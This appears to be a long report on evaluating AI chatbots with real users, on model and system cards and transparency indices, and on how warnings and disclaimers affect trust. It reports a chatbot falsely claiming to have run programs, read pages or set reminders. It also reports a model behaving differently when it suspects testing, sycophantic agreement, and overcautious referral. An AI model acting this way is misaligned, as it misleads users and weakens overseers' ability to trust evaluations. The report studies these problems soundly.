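| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Share containing an explicit refusal |
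|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating an exact answer, as a calculator would | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running a program | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

The refusal rates come from searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they miss subtler admissions. When the assistant didn't refuse, it sometimes responded as if it had done things it hadn't. It summarised web pages it couldn't open, printed invented output for a program it hadn't run, and told one user that it had set a reminder.

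Users couldn't reliably find out what the assistant could do by asking it. Some got a correct answer, but others were told it had abilities it didn't have, or got contradictory replies. One person wanted to compare two files stored online, and the assistant asked for them as attachments. When the person asked how to attach them, it replied that it couldn't receive files. Another user questioned the "random" numbers it had been supplying for a game, and it said they were hypothetical. Some users insisted that the assistant could do something even after it had correctly said it couldn't.

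These mistakes seem to last longer when the failure is hard to see. O'Brien and colleagues used network addresses to roughly identify users, and found that 26 of the 144 who expected web access did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who wanted an image or other non-text output repeated the request, perhaps because a missing picture is obvious. But some of them may have stopped using the tool without having learned anything.

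The 450 conversations are a minimum because the screening will have missed some cases, though a few users may have been testing the assistant rather than mistaken about what it could do. Many current chatbots can also search the web and run code, so the same request might now succeed. But features vary between products that look alike. O'Brien and colleagues suggest displaying each product's features outside the chat, for instance with icons. Experiments on warnings could test whether people notice and act on such displays.

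### What to measure in a trial with users

A trial needs to compare the tool with what people would otherwise use, which may be a search engine for a patient or a medical database for a doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

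Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew enough to describe a case properly but still had plenty of room to improve. The trials used different cases and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise, but together they make a single figure for "accuracy with users" hard to defend.

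Breaking results down by type of user takes a larger sample. With 600 responses per group, as in the medical self-assessment trial, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points either way. For a subgroup that supplies a tenth of the responses, such as people with limited English, it is about 13 points. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate for that subgroup has to recruit extra people from it.

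The average can also hide harm to people who would have been right without help. In *ChatBench*, people who chatted with a model corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Evaluators can use such figures to measure appropriate reliance, or accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test of this with 46 physicians and 736 skin-related decisions, in which the model's answers or citations were sometimes wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but accepted some of the model's mistakes.

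Evaluations need to measure what people do, not only whether they liked the tool. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants. Some acted as advisers, and the rest decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

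### Keeping up with new models

Critics usually object that such trials are out of date by the time they are published. The medical self-assessment trial used models from 2024, collected its data between August and October of that year, and appeared in February 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models and members of the public.

A member of the research team replies, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer models on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. However, some of the evidence on triage comes from tests without human users. In one such test, reported in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, almost all the models, which included GPT-5, tended to send people to a doctor unnecessarily. The researcher Marvin Kopka concluded that newer models don't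 automatically give patients better answers. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also without human users, and attributes some of the measured failures to how testers present the case.

Tests like these can't show whether the exchange between patient and chatbot has improved. They may even point to the wrong problem, since the models in Kopka's test were too cautious, while participants in the 2024 trial tended to underestimate how serious their condition was, with or without a chatbot. Newer models may well ask better questions and explain more clearly, so the 2024 figures shouldn't be applied to them. But their exam scores aren't a reason to assume that people using them now do as well as the models do alone.

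A better reply to the objection is that running the trial accounted for little of the delay. Collecting the data took under eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting staff, doctors and computing. A developer could run the same trial before releasing a model and publish the results at launch. Recent studies have also been quicker. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) followed patients preparing for real appointments through the Google Health app until May 2026 and appeared that October. But it compared a specially designed assistant with a basic chatbot, so it can't show whether either was better than no AI.

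### Simulated users

Evaluators often save time by having a language model play the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), for example, uses Claude Sonnet 5 for this. Such tests are more useful when the simulated users behave more like real ones.

In the medical trial, simulated patients were a poor guide to how people would perform. Bean, Payne and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their results on a scenario also did not predict how well people would do on it, so a developer who used them to find the most dangerous scenarios could easily have fixed the wrong ones.

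*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 tasks to an agent running GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers were politer, volunteered their details at once and seldom complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer, and a prompt designed to make one simulator more realistic made it less realistic overall.

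The errors also vary with the user being simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who relied on the simulations could miss poor service to the groups that most need a separate result.

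Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real conversations to simulate users, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. The training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question from about 0.4 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 for those with Llama. But testing Llama alone, with the full question and a free choice of wording, gave a correlation of 0.61, so the simulator added little for that model. The training also required thousands of conversations with real people, which evaluators would have to collect again if a new model changed how people use chatbots.

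Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents across many tasks, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard ones. If the ranking of the agents changes when people take part, the evaluator should report the change and base any claim about real users on the human results.

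## Documenting evaluations for developers, buyers and researchers

A downstream provider may use evaluation results to choose a model to build on, a buyer may use them to compare two finished tools, and a researcher may want to repeat a test. They usually have only the documents that the developer or an outside tester has published. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single report can serve every reader, because people making different decisions need different information. For example, a benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but probably won't mean much to an investor.

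### What a reader needs besides the score

If a developer announces that its model scored 84% on a test of legal questions, readers need several other facts before using that score.

| Information | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the score belongs to the model on sale |
| Prompt | Whether the wording helped or hurt the model |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort and maximum length | Whether ordinary users get the same performance |
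| Tools and scaffold | How much the surrounding software contributed |
| Number of runs and attempts | Whether 84% is a typical result or the best of several |
| Margin of error | Whether a rival that scored 82% is really worse |
| Who ran the test | Whether the tester had something to gain |
| Contexts left out | Which uses the score doesn't cover |

Settings can differ even within one document. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that reflects most use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but the results don't show how safe the model is at its most capable setting. A buyer might miss this and assume that both sets of results describe the same configuration.

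Differences between versions cause similar problems. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra parallel computing. It tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computing could matter. Because OpenAI states this policy, buyers of Pro at least know that many of the results came from a different configuration.

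The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which a model first scored about 0.15. DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72.

Readers also need an accurate description of the scoring. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its account of how it had graded Claude Mythos 5 on the BenchCAD benchmark, because the account included a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the tests. A researcher who followed the original description could have got a different score and wrongly attributed the difference to the model.

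Untested contexts are easiest to see in a grid like HELM's, where each untested combination is an empty cell. A developer that publishes a list of scores instead has to state which contexts it did not test.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses, and breaks test results down by group, such as age or sex. One example card, for a smile detector, listed finding smiling photographs as an intended use but warned against using the detector to identify emotions, because the people who labelled the pictures had judged only how the faces looked.

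The out-of-scope field suits a smile detector because the developers can foresee its likely mistakes. A chatbot's developer can rule out some uses but can't list everything it hasn't tested. If a chatbot's card doesn't mention tenancy disputes in Amharic, a housing charity can't tell whether the developer tested for them and found no problem, or never thought of them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, along with documents for five leading models. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. The documents used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about usage, which makes it hard to compare models automatically.

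Developers of the leading models now publish system cards, which are much longer and cover safeguards as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model in two configurations. Anthropic claims that the model advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a cybersecurity score for Mythos is a poor guide to how Fable will perform. Such safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic warned that those on the earlier Fable 5 were imperfect and could inappropriately hinder its performance.

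The card for the next version, 5.2, appeared in November. Its early chapters, as listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), cover biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards and the safety of agents, and include a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI agents. The more striking capability claims are in the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). During testing, for example, the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are single successes, so a buyer can't work out a success rate from them.

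The November card also reports a limitation of Anthropic's own tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this belief had affected something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

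This disclosure is unusually candid, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior. It might make the model behave better, worse or just differently, and by a little or a lot. Readers need this estimate most, because without it they can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

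Readers should also record a system card's date, because developers revise these cards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Explaining why the results support the conclusion

Even a complete record of a test doesn't explain why the developer drew a particular conclusion from it. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published reports that gave test results and concluded that their models weren't too dangerous to release. Stein-Perlman's main criticism of these reports is that the companies mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

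In its report on o3, OpenAI said that its models couldn't yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but were close to being able to. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and on the other three it matched or substantially beat human experts. These results seem to suggest that the model was dangerous. OpenAI may have had good reasons for concluding otherwise, but it didn't give them or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

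DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them to human performance, so readers couldn't tell whether a score was high. The model's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that it was safe, but DeepMind didn't say what score would indicate danger.

Developers have good reason to be cautious about thresholds if nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to a real danger, but they can still publish their best guess and explain how uncertain it is. Publishing a threshold before the test would also make it harder to change afterwards. Developers should explain ordinary capability claims in a similar way. For example, a developer that recommends its model for legal work because of an exam score should explain why it expects the score to predict performance in that work, and what evidence would lead it to withdraw the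 recommendation.

These examples are from mid-2025, so they don't show how well developers explain their conclusions now, though cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card suggests that similar gaps remain.

Several groups have proposed standards for reporting evaluations. STREAM (2025) sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. Others include Audit Cards, EvalCards and Eval Factsheets. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues compared 15 earlier formats and tools and found that none combined a reporting framework, test data and descriptions of benchmarks. Most of the reporting formats were also still only proposals. Developers have little reason to fill in another form, particularly if their competitors don't.

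### Assembling the records in one place

Evaluation Cards avoids this problem by collecting information that is already public. Reuel and colleagues first reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a good record should include, and interviewed technical evaluators and policy staff. Their software then combines three kinds of data:

- test results and settings from Every Eval Ever, a community collection;
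- descriptions of benchmarks from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to extract them from papers and online listings;
- details of models from public catalogues.

The software has to work out which records belong together, since one source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4". It links each score to a benchmark, the relevant part of that benchmark, and a scoring rule. It then checks whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. Researchers can see which fields are missing, while other readers get a plain summary, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

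By June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in one collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. Most tests have only two such fields, the temperature and the maximum length of the answer, and each was missing from over 93% of the combinations. For agents, the fields describing the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. The check doesn't require the prompt, the number of runs or the margin of error, so a result can pass it and still be impossible to repeat. But a field may also be missing from the collection because the developer published it in a PDF that the software never read.

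The same caution applies to comparing developers with outside testers. In 180 cases where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, outside testers had supplied 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers had supplied none. Developers may report less, but outside testers often use standard evaluation software whose records are easy to import, which would also raise their figure.

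Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields they looked for (10.7%). This probably reflects their method more than poor documentation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93% of the fields and the rest 11%. The missing information may well be in papers that the software hasn't yet processed.

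More worryingly, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, so for nearly all of them readers have no other party's result to compare. Of the 181 groups of comparable scores reported by several organisations, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than 5%. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

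That doesn't mean half of all published scores are wrong, because the 181 groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection, and the 5% threshold ignores chance, which matters on small benchmarks. Some disagreements may also be matching errors. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software identified only 77.4% correctly. One of the largest differences is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on a harder version of MMLU, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two testers may not have used the same model. Even so, a buyer who finds one score for a model should expect that another careful tester could get a noticeably different one.

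Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation, which they call "safetywashing". Their completeness figure shows only whether the documentation exists. A benchmark with every field filled in could still have an answer key full of mistakes, or questions that models have seen in training. Reuel and colleagues therefore don't give grades or pass marks, though they accept that people may still misread the figure. Good documentation helps people who read it spot a weak test.

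### Scoring developers on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies rather than individual results. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what it reveals about the model, and how it distributes the model and tracks its use. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on the indicators and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. After scoring all 13, they gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

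*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of just over 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much less companies were disclosing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, though this isn't a perfect comparison because the 2024 average included some companies that the new edition left out. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

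Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Those drops would be hard to explain by stricter indicators alone, because IBM and Writer improved under the same indicators.

Evaluation was one of the areas where companies disclosed the most. Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclose a wide range of tests of their models' capabilities and risks. But they often say little about their methods, leave out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and only sometimes let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell which scores partly reflect memorized answers.

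### Documentation for people who adapt models

Anyone can download and change an open-weight model. A firm can fine-tune it and publish the result without contacting the original developer, so the firm may have only the documentation to rely on. Chae, Kim and colleagues argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that model cards don't give such firms the information they need.

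A study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 found that all but two had a model card, and 75.2% included some safety information. But the safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions in which safeguards stop working. The most popular models weren't better documented than the others. These figures probably overstate how well the models are documented, since the researchers searched for safety keywords, which a card can contain without being informative.

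Their more original complaint is about the other models used to develop a model. Developers often train one model on text written by another, or use another model to judge its answers. The new model may pick up the older one's habits, such as refusing to discuss certain topics. If the older model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its text could also pass them on to the new one. A firm that doesn't know about the older model won't know to check for these problems.

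Chae and colleagues therefore propose a "safety card" that lists a model's ancestry, meaning the models and generated data that influenced it, and describes how the model behaves under realistic misuse, such as a long conversation that gradually becomes more harmful. They treat benchmark results as optional and less important than ancestry. For a firm building a product, benchmark results seem more important. Knowing a model's ancestry can help the firm decide what to test, but only testing will show how often the model fails. And because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, the firm needs to test its own version whatever the original card contains.

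Chae and colleagues also want the card, the developer's rules on acceptable use and the licence to be consistent. Only 21.2% of the models had such rules, and common open-source licences grant such broad rights that they may override the rules. One objection is that disclosures such as privacy notices often don't help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that firms adapting a model have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, though they accept that an overlong card would defeat its purpose. A harder problem is that documentation gets lost as people modify and republish a model. Chae and colleagues suggest attaching it in a signed, machine-readable form that would carry over to each new version.

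### What developers have reason to withhold

Developers of closed models often have commercial reasons for keeping details secret. Mamirov and colleagues note that full documentation can reveal a company's training methods, data sources and architecture choices to competitors. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, it didn't disclose their size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!* Safety and reliable testing are also good reasons for secrecy, because details of some dangerous-capability tests could help people misuse a model, and published test questions can leak into training data.

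But these reasons cover only some of the information that readers need.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Size, architecture and training methods | Trade secrets | Which version it tested |
| Training data | Trade secrets | How much the data overlaps with the test questions |
| Test questions | Leakage, and sometimes misuse | Their number, subjects and languages, with a few samples |
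| Prompts and tools for dangerous tasks | Misuse | How much effort went into elicitation, and who checked it |
| The developer's own scaffold | Trade secrets | What tools it provides, and scores with a public scaffold |
| Settings, number of runs and margin of error | None in most cases | All of it |
| Who ran the test and which contexts they left out | None in most cases | All of it |

Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for not reporting how much of a benchmark overlaps with the training data. A developer can state that 3% of the benchmark's questions appeared in its data without revealing anything else the data contained. The risk that questions will leak is a better reason to keep them private, but the developer should then let an outside evaluator check them in confidence.

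The index offers some evidence that companies have more choice than they suggest. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points for disclosing how they built their models as the other nine did. They have trade secrets too, but their customers may be in a better position to demand answers. (They may also have less to lose, since most of them aren't competing to build the most capable model.)

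Effort is probably the main obstacle to documenting settings and numbers of runs. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time and requires cooperation between teams that usually work separately. This reasonably explains a thin chapter on a model's limits, which someone has to research and write. It is a less convincing explanation for leaving out the temperature or maximum answer length, because a developer has to choose these before running a test and can save them with the score.

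## Telling users what the tool does badly

System cards rarely reach the people who use chatbots. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 29% of the users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of the builders. Developers who want users to know a tool's limits therefore have to state them in the product.

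### Six ways to state a limit

A user has to notice a warning, understand it and act on it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) takes this sequence from earlier research on warnings. The form of the message affects what each step involves.

| Form | What the user must notice | What the user must understand | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice, such as "AI can make mistakes" | A line that looks the same in every conversation | That it applies to this answer | Work out what to check and how |
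| Warning tied to the topic | A message that appears when the subject comes up | Which part of the task tends to go wrong | Take the step it recommends |
| Expressed uncertainty | A phrase, score or highlight in the answer | Which claim is in doubt, and how much | Check that claim |
| Referral to a professional | A sentence, often near the end of a long answer | Whether it is routine or urgent | Contact the professional, perhaps at some cost |
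| Refusal | Very little, since there is no answer | Whether the tool can't do the task or isn't allowed to | Look elsewhere instead of rephrasing the request |
| Help page | That the page exists | Which of its limits apply to the task | Remember them when using the tool |

A warning can lose users at each step, and the losses compound. If 70% of users notice it, 70% of those understand it and 70% of those act on it, only 34% do what the developer hoped. A standing notice is easy to add and covers every use, but it relies almost entirely on users to notice, understand and act on it. A refusal works even on people who never read warnings, but it also blocks requests that the tool would have handled well.

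Users can also notice a warning and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Todkar's survey of 52 people, one respondent trusted the AI more because they took a disclaimer as a sign that it was aware of its limitations.

### Disclaimers and referrals in medical answers

Chatbots already refer people to professionals in most medical answers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 real patients' questions, which produced 908 answers. The questions came from online consultation sites and described undiagnosed symptoms, with no mention of an earlier visit to a doctor about them. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

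GPT-4o then rated each answer on a five-point scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse, advice to see a doctor, and advice to see a doctor urgently. Some form of referral appeared in 97% of the answers, and all four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions.

| Model | Answers with advice to see a doctor, urgently or not | Urgent referrals | Urgent referrals for low-urgency questions |
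|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 51 | 2 |

The counts suggest opposite problems in two of the models. GPT-4o advised seeing a doctor for 38 of the 40 high-urgency questions, but it gave urgent referrals for at most 21 of them, so it failed to tell at least 19 of those patients to hurry. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals, at least 47 of them to people whose questions weren't high urgency. If nearly every answer tells the patient to see a doctor, the patient learns little from that advice, so getting the urgency right is what matters.

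The counts are approximate, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed only moderately with doctors' ratings for some models (from 0.42 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reis and colleagues also didn't check whether the rest of the medical advice was correct.

Newer models also refer people far more often than they disclaim expertise. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. It found that 85% recommended a professional, while 11% included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The models referred 95% of patients and caregivers but only 66% of clinicians who asked about the same cases. Referring clinicians less often is sensible, but a chatbot usually can't verify that someone is a clinician.

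### How specific warnings affect trust

A better warning might first change how much people trust the tool. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four more detailed messages in a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce such errors.

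Everyone then read the same five health conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about trust. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 in the baseline group. The effect size d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) was −0.45. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 more than general ones on the same measure. Explaining how errors arise had no statistically significant effect.

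The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health information. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One participant discounted the examples because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT.

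The effects varied with how much people already knew about AI, which Zhou, Tu and colleagues measured with a two-question quiz. In the baseline group, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among these people and brought them closer to those who knew more. The cards raised confidence only among people with high quiz scores, and lowered it most among people who said they didn't enjoy analytical thinking. These comparisons were exploratory. Three of the ten tests gave significant results, and only the link between AI knowledge and confidence would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

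The cards' effect also depended on the task. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help in living with a condition or impairment (d = −0.30). They made no detectable difference for healthy living or for emotional companionship, the only use for which every group preferred chatbots. Companionship preferences may not have changed because most people don't choose a chatbot for company based on its accuracy.

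The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone made better decisions. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the tool too much, and a fall in confidence may be good for someone who was confidently wrong. The cards were also more like a short lesson than a warning label. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which few people would tolerate in an ordinary chat.

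### How warnings affect decisions

A larger experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, used warnings short enough for a real product. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw one of three banners throughout the chat, or none. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

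The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw those two were about as likely as other participants to believe they had been right in the conflict, and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, but the two effects differ less than their title suggests. The strongest banner reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they had been right by 0.09, and only the first reduction was statistically significant. The true reduction in that belief could be as large as 0.20, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment does show that any benefit is small, even when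 the warning describes exactly what the chatbot is doing.

Medical disclaimers have given mixed results. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers varied in accuracy, tone and whether they carried a disclaimer. People trusted the inaccurate answers about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale, but 11% to 36% of them, depending on the answer, still thought a wrong answer was accurate. The most convincing wrong answer attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration.

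The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to nearly 90% for those without. But the study's design makes it almost impossible to isolate the disclaimers' effect. Six of the ten accurate answers had a disclaimer, but only one of the five inaccurate answers did. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, and Denecke and Gabarron judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician. The findings on tone are more useful to a designer. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answer was tentative, so a word like "probably" may not be enough to convey doubt.

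To test whether a warning improves decisions, an experiment has to record what people do with both good and bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did this with 400 recruits in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The researchers then showed them advice from GPT-4o, chosen at random from good and bad versions, and had them answer again.

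The researchers counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. Let r be the share of helpful advice that people followed, and w the share of unhelpful advice that they followed. Their measure of appropriate reliance is

Appropriate reliance ratio = r / w

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. Suppose, with invented figures, that people follow 70% of good advice and 50% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.4. A warning that makes people less willing to follow any advice might reduce these to 56% and 40%. Over-reliance falls, but the ratio stays at 1.4 because people are no better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that reduces only the share of bad advice they follow, from 50% to 35%, raises the ratio to 2.

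The experiment compared plain advice with three alternatives: a disclaimer, highlights on words the model was unsure of, and advice that only hinted at the answer. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio. The other two made people reject more bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. On the jars, none of the three raised the ratio.

It is a little surprising that the disclaimer worked, since it was just a general reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. It may have worked because people could act on it by rereading the question, whereas a reminder to verify a diagnosis would be much harder to act on. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems too pessimistic about the LSAT result, although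 the disclaimer didn't measurably improve people's final scores. The result also needs repeating, because the experiment used only two LSAT questions in one short session, and Bo and colleagues expect users to start ignoring a disclaimer they see every day.

People got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% with advice, but would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Their confidence also tended to rise more when they were wrong to accept or reject the advice than when they were right, so confidence is a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

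### Showing uncertainty in the answer

Unlike a warning about the whole product, uncertainty expressed in individual answers could help users identify which ones are likely to be wrong. This works only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, and if users interpret the uncertainty correctly. Asking a chatbot about its own abilities is an unreliable way to check the first condition.

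In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Participants could search the web and follow links before deciding.

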